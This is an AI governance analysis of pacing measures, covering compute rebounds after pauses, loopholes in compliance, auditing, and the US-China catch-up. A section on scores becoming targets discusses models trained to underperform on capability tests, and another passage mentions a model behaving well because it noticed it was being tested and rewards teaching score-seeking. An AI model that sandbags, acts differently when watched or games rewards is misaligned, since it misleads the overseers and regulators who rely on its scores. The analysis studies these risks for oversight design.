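The rebound comes from the seven eighths of the company's compute that is not used for capability research during the slowdown. If the company puts half its compute back into that research, it has 200 units for it instead of 50. In Gan's scenario, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. The AI Futures Project expects a stronger effect. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports the project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an AI-driven acceleration about five times as fast. The last column of the table applies that estimate to smaller increases.

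| Compute doubles every | Growth in a one-year pause | Share needed to repeat the original path | Speed with the old half share, Gan | Speed with the old half share, AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 12.5% | 2 times | 2.6 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 25% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 35% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| No growth | None | 50% | No change | No change |

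Lower investment during a pause therefore shrinks the rebound without removing it.

Chips moved to customers during a pause can also return to research afterwards, but the company would have to cut customers' service to move them back. If customers had all 400 units at the end of the pause and the company went back to giving them 45 per cent, their share would fall to 180 units. That would anger customers and reduce revenue, so a company might make the change slowly. But it might move faster under pressure from rivals, and customers would still have four times the 45 units they had before the pause.

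### Whether a rebound is dangerous

Gan also examines a pause in which safety research produces nothing, so that extra time brings no new protection. If compute stood still, such a pause could only add state hazard. With growing compute, the company moves through later levels faster than it would have done and spends less time with its most dangerous models. The change in hazard is

state hazard while waiting − state hazard avoided by moving faster afterwards

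A 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 per cent. All of this benefit comes from faster progress after the pause, which removes 0.201 from the cumulative hazard, while waiting adds 0.028. Takeoff lasts 11.2 months after the pause instead of 18, so the pause delays its end by only 5.2 months.

If the pause starts later, the saving hardly changes but waiting costs more, because the company is holding a more dangerous model. The two are equal when the pause starts at month 12.8, and a pause that starts after that raises the risk. (The turning point of month 15.9 in the earlier analysis assumed that safety research works and that compute doesn't grow during the pause.)

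The result holds only if compute keeps growing at its old rate and later models are much more dangerous per month than early ones. If state hazard were the same at every level, any pause would add danger, because takeoff would end later. The calculation also leaves out any danger after takeoff. With a 36-month takeoff, the turning point moves to month 30. In both scenarios it falls five to six months before the full-speed takeoff would have ended, and a regulator wouldn't know that date in advance.

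This result depends most on the assumption that an advance carries the same step hazard at any speed, which supporters of the overhang argument deny. If an advance made twice as fast were twice as dangerous, the pause at the start of the same scenario would add about 0.29 of step hazard, more than the 0.17 it saves overall, and would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 78 per cent. Nobody has measured how step hazard changes with speed, so it is unknown whether the rebound would help or harm.

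The harm also depends on how high the risk would have been without the measure. Forethought observes that if rapid AI progress is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times as fast can't make matters much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented rapid acceleration, and the risk was only 10 per cent, a large overhang could cause the acceleration the measure was meant to prevent.

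### Releasing the limit gradually

Three rules that each allow a maximum delay of a year show how much depends on the release. In one, the company pauses for a year and then returns to its old research share. In another, it never pauses but keeps capability research at 7.7 per cent of compute throughout. In the last, it pauses for a year and then follows the replay path, using an eighth of its compute for capability research. Gan's formulas give these delays, in months:

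| Capability level due at full speed in | Pause, then old share | Permanent 7.7% share | Pause, then replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 10.6 | 3.8 | 12 |
| Month 9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 12 |
| Month 15 | 6.1 | 11.1 | 12 |
| Month 18 | 5.2 | 12 | 12 |

The progress made in the last three months at full speed takes about 2.2 months after a pause with no further limit, 3.9 months under the permanent share, and exactly three months on the replay path. To enforce the replay path, a regulator would limit the company's research compute to what it would have used a year earlier, until takeoff ended. Auditors would need a record of how fast compute was growing before the pause.

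A regulator could also lift a limit in small steps and tighten it again if capability measurements showed models improving too quickly. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag on the models used for research, models also become available gradually, as each one reaches the required age. But if a government abolished the lag suddenly, companies could use the newest models at once.

Little progress builds up during repeated short waits to be released afterwards. Gould and Bostock found that a repeated 60-day wait causes a delay of 126 days, about twice the length of a single wait, whereas Gan's one-off 12-month pause delays the end of takeoff by less than six months. The models differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

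### Destroying the stock

Far more compute could build up during a long international agreement than during a domestic pause. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, would hold back software from about 2030 while compute continued to grow. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By its estimate of the effect of compute, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. Under Gan's square-root assumption, it would take about five weeks in 2033. Companies would also publish new algorithms that the deal forbade them to use, and a country that broke the deal could adopt them all at once.

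Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal broke down, the world should return to roughly where it was before the deal. Governments would therefore destroy the data centres built since the deal. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. Chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side.

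Forethought doubts that governments would detect a violation and act on it within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to act. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation, but here the country enforcing the deal would be the one attacking, and it would expect retaliation against its own data centres. If the United States broke the agreement and the two sides destroyed each other's new data centres, China's compute would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth, because America would have more old chips in storage. China might therefore prefer to race with the chips it had. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

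Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the strikes without human approval. But governments would then have to trust AI to decide whether to bomb another country's property, under an agreement that exists because people can't yet be sure AI is safe.

Forethought prefers to stop the growth of chips and let software improve slowly, which would leave less progress to catch up on after the slowdown. It admits two drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't read, and software improvements leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought would still let software improve first, mainly because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The AI Futures Project considers destroying chips less important for a domestic measure, which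 it expects to gain only about a year.

### Signs of a large rebound

Some conditions for a large rebound can be checked before a measure starts. Orders and construction contracts show how many chips will arrive during the slowdown, and a company's accounts show whether inference sales alone could pay for more chips. If the company depends on investors who are betting on much better models, a training limit is more likely to reduce its chip purchases.

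The regulator also needs to know how much extra compute speeds up research. A company could give similar research teams different amounts of compute for a few months and compare their progress. If four times the compute roughly doubled a team's speed, Gan's assumption would be about right. A much smaller gain would suggest that people or ideas limit progress more. The test would miss some effects that appear only when the whole company has more compute.

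Long contracts with customers would also slow the return of chips to research. The AI Futures Project wants governments to develop ways to modify data centres so that they can run only inference, and this would make the chips harder to return to training. Auditors could also list the unused training data and untested methods that each company holds when the measure begins, then check how fast the list grows.

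The rule for ending the measure is the easiest sign of a rebound to check. A large rebound is most likely if a government plans to lift the limit on a fixed date or in an emergency, without capping how much compute companies may then move into capability research.

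## Ways companies can comply without slowing down

AI research needs several inputs, and a company that has to use less of one can use more of another, which economists call substitution. A measure can limit an input or, as Larsen and Dean (2026) note in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, make companies use their inputs less efficiently. The size of the delay depends on how well the other inputs make up for the limited one. A company can substitute while following the rule exactly, by putting its money into whatever the rule still allows.

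### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits for the result of pretraining, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

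*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures behind this argument. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
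| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Better pretraining raised OpenAI's scores from 127 to 137, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning then raised them to 149 with almost no change in loss. Similarly, three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

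METR found that since the start of 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times as fast as before, without a comparable speed-up in the capability index. A regulator therefore couldn't say how many months of delay a given limit on loss would produce.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then probably build smarter models despite a limit on pretraining. They still support the limit because it would slow some of the work and could grow into a broader standard. Their support seems reasonable if governments or companies extend the limit, but a limit on pretraining alone could leave most of the route to dangerous AI unrestricted.

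Kaplan also worries that the substitute is more dangerous. Companies under a pretraining limit would probably take smaller pretrained models and apply far more reinforcement learning. Flawed rewards can then teach a model to seek a high score by any means. Anthropic gave four models of different sizes the same generation of later training and ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour. The smallest model scored worst, at 3.19, and the largest best, at 2.67.

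This is weak evidence for Kaplan's worry. The largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which could explain its good behaviour, and Anthropic didn't compare light with heavy reinforcement learning. OpenAI has the opposite concern, that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can't read it. If Kaplan is right, a pretraining limit could backfire even while it delayed progress. A limit that covered both pretraining and reinforcement learning would avoid this problem.

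### Compute thresholds

A threshold on training compute looks harder to get around because a very large training run is difficult to hide. Legislators already use such thresholds to decide which models fall under safety rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. These laws impose duties such as publishing a safety framework and don't limit training compute, but a pacing measure could use the same thresholds.

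Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, fell below the 10²⁶ line. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the count included reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir_Nesov pointed out in a comment there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The disclosure shows that a company can advance the frontier without crossing the line, but not that the very best models fall below it.

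Kaplan expects the gap to widen. Even a developer that did not limit the speed of its research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single run. This fits the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run at the threshold achieves as much as a run 3.5 times larger would have a year earlier, or one ten times larger 22 months earlier. If a regulator cut the threshold to a tenth, algorithmic progress would cancel the effect in less than two years.

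Caputo (2025), *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned about this kind of rule almost two years earlier. Caputo, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that laws on frontier AI are based on the assumption that better models come from bigger pretraining runs, although pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits and companies were turning to models that reason for longer when in use. A training threshold does not cover that reasoning, which happens after training.

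The warning about reasoning was right. After reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier of Epoch AI's index rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and reasoning. The stall in pretraining did not last, however. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Thresholds now miss strong models partly because companies have become much better at pretraining.

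California's law already counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't avoid it by moving work there from initial training, but it can stay under the threshold by training more efficiently. McCandlish said that the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

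A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models for a while, along with more harmless ones. The larger problem for a pacing measure is that a limit on single training runs doesn't restrict the experiments through which companies learn to do more with less compute. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute avoid this weakness because they also leave little compute for experiments. The EU has a partial answer: exceeding its threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below it.

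### From public release to internal use

A rule on releasing models doesn't restrict a company's internal use of them. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the capability index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. At 14 points a year, the difference is about six months of progress, so a regulator who tested only public models would have been that far behind.

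Longer release delays could even speed up research if customers lose interest in the older models and leave the company with spare chips.

Amodei's proposed waiting period directly addresses internal use, but Gould and Bostock found that it causes little delay because the previous model is nearly as good. The wait also applies only before a "much more capable" model helps to build the next one, so a company could avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Preventing this would require comparing each model with the one in use at the last wait, so that small steps add up.

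According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei is more optimistic than the AI Futures Project about Anthropic's six-week delay. He expects continuing research to offset part of the delay, but by no means all.

### Rushing before the start date

A company that expects a limit has a reason to do the restricted work before the limit starts. Suppose a government gives six months' notice of the nine-month lag on models used for AI research, and a company hurries to finish its next model a month before the rule starts instead of three months after. It can then use that model for research in the eighth month of the rule instead of the twelfth, but it may have shortened the safety tests to do so.

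The incentive is stronger if a company's allowance depends on its past research compute. One way to prevent a rebound is to limit research compute to what the company would have used a year earlier. A company that expected this limit could raise it by moving as many chips as possible into research beforehand.

No pacing rule has had a start date, so nobody knows how much companies would rush to get work done before one took effect. Regulators can reduce the incentive by basing allowances on a period before anyone proposed the rule, and by restricting models already in training as well as new ones. Both need records that companies may not have kept. A pause that starts immediately would prevent rushing but leave auditors no time to prepare.

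### The loopholes in the AI Futures Project's options

The AI Futures Project points out loopholes in its own proposals, but it offers no remedy for companies stockpiling training data before a full pause. Stockpiling doesn't break the pause, since a company has no compute to train on the data until the pause ends, but it would make the rebound larger.

The minimum share for outside customers depends on the ban on buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Auditors inside the company would enforce the ban. I think this would work fairly well for large purchases, because the data has to enter a training run, where an auditor with full access can see it. It's harder to know where the data came from, and a supplier might pass off AI-generated text as human work.

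Companies could also meet the minimum for safety research by calling capability work safety work. They would be strongly tempted to, because safety research uses little of their compute. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. If research takes about two thirds of the company's compute, safety gets roughly 4 per cent of the total, and a 25 per cent minimum would require a sixfold increase. Anthropic notes that safety research tends to need less compute than training large models. A company might therefore run out of useful safety projects long before it reached the minimum.

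The group proposes making companies publish their safety research, which is clever because the auditor doesn't have to decide what counts as safety. But the group admits that companies may then keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which makes the research less relevant to the models that matter. Every exception that lets a company keep something secret weakens the deterrent. Publication also helps developers that the rule doesn't cover.

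Under the nine-month lag, auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The group would like exemptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them. Dropping the exemptions would stop the abuse, but it would also keep the newest models out of the safety work that the delay is meant to make time for.

Most of these remedies rely on embedded auditors, who would have a lot of activity to monitor. Anthropic analysed more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working on its systems at the same time, far more than any team of people could follow.

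Random checks can help catch capability work that companies have mislabelled. In the full version of the compute proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), companies would log every computing job and label it as capability work or not. About every two weeks, each company would publish a summary describing perhaps 30 supposedly non-capability projects, picked at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96 per cent of the time. But reviewers would also have to recognise the project as capability work. If they recognised only one in five mislabelled projects, the chance of catching any would fall to about 45 per cent per report.

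Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown under pressure, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company with a 15 per cent cap on capability research could be using 21 per cent, or 40 per cent more than the rule allows. Under Gan's square-root assumption, its research would go about 18 per cent faster than intended. This would shorten the delay, but much of it would remain, since the company in Dean and Larsen's example would otherwise spend 64 per cent of its compute on capability research.

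### When the score becomes the target

The last loophole the AI Futures Project describes involves the capability tests a government would use to adjust its limits. If higher scores bring tighter limits, a company might train its models to do badly on purpose. Auditors could give a model a little extra training on research tasks, which should bring out an ability it already has. They could also use AI to search the company's research for signs that it had trained a model to underperform. Extra training is the more convincing remedy because it doesn't depend on finding a record of the deception.

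A company can also keep its score down without hiding anything. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The Epoch Capabilities Index works reasonably well today because companies want to do well on many benchmarks. If a government tightened compute limits whenever the index rose too quickly, a company could concentrate on skills that the benchmarks barely cover, such as running long experiments, and neglect the rest. Its score would rise slowly while its research sped up, and there would be no deception for extra training to reveal.

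Kaplan argues that the index is still much harder to distort than pretraining loss, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to lower its score. Customers never see the loss, so a company could worsen it with small changes to training without losing sales. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z.

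That argument works for public models, but internal models have no customers to disappoint, and they are the ones that speed up research. Regulators would need to test them too, using some private tasks that change over time, and compare the scores with what the company's staff use the models for.

### Developers outside the rule

Governments usually apply rules for frontier AI only to the largest developers, so smaller companies, open-weight projects (which publish their models for anyone to download) and academic groups can continue. If the largest developers slow down, researchers and investors may move to these other groups.

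A well-funded smaller company can now afford a large training run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half that in training. At the lower speed, 20,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under four months, and 2,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ in the same time. An open-weight project can spend even less by starting from a published model and paying only for the later training.

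backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure undermines plans to verify a slowdown by monitoring compute. AI 2040: Plan A assumed that it would be safe to publish better algorithms because governments would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If 10²⁶ operations are enough for a frontier model, smaller clusters that nobody is watching may become dangerous sooner than the plan assumed.

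I think the figure makes small developers look closer than they are. It covers only a model's final training, not the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train it so cheaply. A small company doesn't have those methods, but could get them by hiring Anthropic's staff, through a leak, or from research that a pacing rule had forced Anthropic to publish.

Regulated companies may also help move the work elsewhere. They could invest in a smaller developer, rent it chips or pay a university to run experiments, then use the results. Compute outside the company is one of Dean and Larsen's biggest worries, and they note that it can become a problem without outright deception.

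A rule that covered every laboratory would be expensive to enforce and would burden a lot of harmless research. Small developers affect when dangerous AI arrives only if they get close to the frontier, so a regulator could exempt them until their models reach a set capability score. Tests would have to be frequent, because a developer with good methods could pass that score in a single training run, and a later rule could not recall any weights already published.

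### Early signs for an auditor

Most of these signs are changes, so auditors need records from before the measure was announced. Each sign may have an innocent explanation and is only a reason to look more closely.

| Route | Early sign | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Capability scores rise while pretraining loss stays flat | Chip-hours for each stage of training |
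| Longer reasoning | The company's own staff and agents use more compute per task | Logs of internal inference |
| Better algorithms | New models match older ones that took far more compute | Scores and total operations for every model |
| Internal use | The gap between the best internal and public models widens | Test results for unreleased models |
| Rushing before the start | Training runs, data generation and research compute jump after the announcement | Monthly records from before the proposal |
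| Capability work under a safety label | Safety compute rises without more safety staff or findings | Random projects, and whether their results reach the main training code |
| Outside suppliers | Spending on data and contract research rises | Invoices and the origin of training data |
| Low scores on purpose | A little extra training raises scores sharply | Tasks that staff give the model but its scores suggest it can't do |
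| Developers outside the rule | Staff, investment or rented chips move to smaller developers | New employers of departing staff, and the company's investments and chip leases |

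## Whether other countries overtake

Opponents of a slowdown in the United States most often object that China would carry on. American companies would then lose a month of their lead for every month they stood still, until Chinese companies passed them. Amodei partly agrees, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and asks how large a lead would be enough, but people in Washington had no clear answer.

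The usual reply is that Chinese developers would slow down too, because some of their progress comes from American companies. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls this drafting, after the way cyclists save effort by riding close behind one another. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models, buy training data at a lower price once it is some months old, and pick up methods from publications, gossip and sometimes theft. If the American companies slow down, there is less to copy. The dispute is therefore about how fast Chinese developers would progress on their own.

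### How far behind China is

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on its capability index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk would add about two months to account for models that American companies haven't released.

Other measures of the gap give different results. NDTV reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that China's leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could widen to nine months.

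The gap between the best American and Chinese models looks small on a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March the American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 2.7 per cent. If the scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of how many months ahead the American model is, since both models can handle most everyday questions.

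All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A pacing measure depends on the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach a leader that had stopped. The two are equal only if the follower would keep its present speed without an advancing leader to follow.

### What drafting is worth

The best-known estimate of the American lead, which ChinaTalk describes, comes from the Institute for Progress and starts from compute. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The Institute then used evidence such as DeepSeek's published experiments to estimate that Chinese companies win back about 6.5 months, or half the lead, through distillation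 (training a model on another model's outputs).

Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each accounts for about 3.25 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likewise equates the gain from distillation with having four times as many chips, which is two doublings.

Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves a lag close to Epoch's, but at least one of these figures must be wrong. Distillation alone accounts for the whole difference, which leaves nothing for cheap data, stolen secrets or borrowed ideas, and ChinaTalk suspects that these push the total above 6.5 months. Yet if unreleased models put the real lag at nine months, all forms of drafting together could account for only four months, unless the compute advantage is worth more than 13.

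Companies distil models on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that, according to an Anthropic report, three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. American companies now use over half their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Distillation passes on what a model has learned this way without the expensive trial and error.

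In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Outsiders would probably gain less from copying a model this way, because DeepSeek was copying its own model and had full access to its reasoning.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) accepts that copied reasoning is an efficient start for a new model but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also says distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and points to original research by Chinese companies. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined how the three companies in Anthropic's first report had used Anthropic's models and judged the impact very mixed. The number of messages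 these companies sent shows how hard they tried, not how much their models improved.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reported reason was that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would be unlikely to let ByteDance surpass it. This supports the view that a follower slows as it approaches a leader that has stopped. But a company that copies because copying is quick could put more effort into original research once little was left to copy.

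### New barriers to copying

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to spot customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these customers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI hired people to try to recover the hidden reasoning, and ChinaTalk reports that their success rate fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse, which makes failed attempts expensive. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

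Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, some of whom also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved a great deal after training on these reconstructions.

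Programming is the skill that matters most for automated AI research, and it is also the hardest to protect from copying. When a customer's software runs Claude, the customer has to see which files it edits and which tests it runs. A rival can record those steps, check the code by running it, and train on the code that works. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report came from MiniMax, which concentrated on this kind of programming.

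The law offers little protection against distillation. The Institute for Law & AI argues that copyright and patents fit it poorly, and that trade-secret law is hard to apply because a distiller typically uses only outputs available to any customer.

Companies also cannot hide that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several laboratories also released reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one.

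If the barriers hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, so a pacing measure could last longer before Chinese companies catch up. But Chinese companies would also depend less on American ones, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

### Limits on inputs and delays in release

A US measure could restrict the inputs companies use to build models or require them to hold back finished models. ChinaTalk considers these separately and concludes that limits on inputs would erase a sizable part of the US lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up much of its compute falls behind by less than one might expect.

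The Institute for Progress's figures give a rough idea of the loss. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, halving the compute for capability research would eventually delay progress by about three months. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares would in effect leave 10 per cent of compute for that research, counting the spillover from safety work. If the share started at half, that would be a fivefold cut and a delay of about 7.5 months. A 13-month compute lead could absorb this delay, but the observed lag of about seven months could not if drafting remained as valuable as it is today. Drafting should become less valuable as the gap narrows, though these figures aren't enough to estimate how quickly.

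Suppose distillation and similar methods bring Chinese companies six months closer to American ones, and American companies delay each new release by an extra six months. The Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or even widen. It also doubts that Chinese companies would gain all the revenue American companies lose. But a release delay does not prevent the theft of model weights or stop researchers from sharing what they know.

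### Catching a leader that has stopped

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the takeoff model from the earlier papers to include a follower in another country. The follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that drafting closes each month. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and drafting slows, until only the follower's own research closes the last stretch. If own research runs at a constant speed a and the gap starts at G, then

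catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG ÷ a

The ratio u is the follower's rate of progress from drafting divided by its rate of progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. A follower that had been keeping pace catches up in (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u times its lag. The table applies this formula to a lag of six months.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from drafting | Months to catch a stopped leader |
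|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Half | 8.3 |
| 80 per cent | 12 |
| 94 per cent | 18 |

Gan assumes that China would take 12 months to catch up if the United States paused, a figure that is the AI Futures Project's judgement and not a finding. The group also estimates that China is four to eight months behind. Gan calculated from these 12 months and a six-month lag that drafting, the progress a follower gains from the leader's work, must supply 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start of the pause. Nobody has measured that share, and if it is nearer half, a year-long American pause would end with China ahead.

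A leader that slows without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research does. In Gan's example, this takes only 0.86 per cent of the leader's compute, because the follower's own research runs as if the follower had only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute.

The Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to one suggests a stronger rival. If Chinese companies did research as efficiently as American ones and gave it half their compute, the leader would need a sixteenth of the half it used to devote to research, or about 3 per cent of its compute, to stay ahead. With a ratio of ten to one it would need 5 per cent, which is exactly what the AI Futures Project's minimum shares leave for research. The margin is thin and depends on how many chips Chinese companies really have.

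A narrow lead is also a weak position because the leader would have less time to respond to a sudden advance.

### Rules that lower one country's risk and raise the world's

In Gan's model, a cap on monthly risk and a lag on research models both make the leader safer if it has no rival, but make the world more dangerous if a follower is racing at full speed. The table gives the percentage chance of catastrophe from either country.

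| Leader's rule | World | From the leader | From the follower | World, if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, both race | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
| 12-month pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 |
| Minimum shares: 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41 | 11 | 31 | 86 |
| Extra safety compute taken from customers, no delay | 57 | 41 | 16 | 99 |
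| Lag on research models | 87 | 51 | 36 | 97 |
| Cap on monthly risk | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 |

The cap and the lag delay the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, so the follower almost catches up and both run highly dangerous models for months. Minimum shares spread the delay over the whole of takeoff, so less of it falls when models are most capable. The follower still accounts for most of the remaining danger under minimum shares. If the leader cut its research share to 0.85 per cent, takeoff would last 47 months and the follower's part of the danger would rise from 31 to 64 points.

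The middle columns make the strong assumption that the first country to finish takeoff somehow ends the danger from the other. The last column drops this assumption, and every rule then leaves a risk of at least 86 per cent. The follower in the model learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. If it learned equally fast, minimum shares with 7.7 per cent for capability research would reduce the risk to 51 per cent, instead of 90 per cent. If it kept its slower pace but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would fall to 35 per cent. Publishing safety research could therefore reduce the risk more than a further delay would, at least if the rival chooses to use it.

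Anything that slows the follower lets the leader pause for longer before the follower catches up. In the model, halving the rate of drafting raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months. These changes correspond roughly to better security and tighter chip controls, respectively, but the model doesn't cover which would be easier to achieve.

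### Why a mutual pause gets harder to police

If both countries paused together, the gap in capability would stay fixed. But if each side kept adding chips, a country that secretly restarted in the second year would have more compute than if it had restarted at the beginning. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen leader if it broke the agreement on the first day, 8.6 months if it did so after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a secret project would find it in time at the start of the pause, but not a year later.

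Gan then asks when both countries would still choose to take part. Each gets a value of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats and escapes detection gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other side restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32 per cent

If inspectors find a secret project at an average rate of m per month, they have a 32 per cent chance of finding it within a window of w months when m × w is 0.383. Each country loses 27 × m to inspection, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 0.0556. The window must therefore last at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which one or both countries would rather race than accept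 enough inspection.

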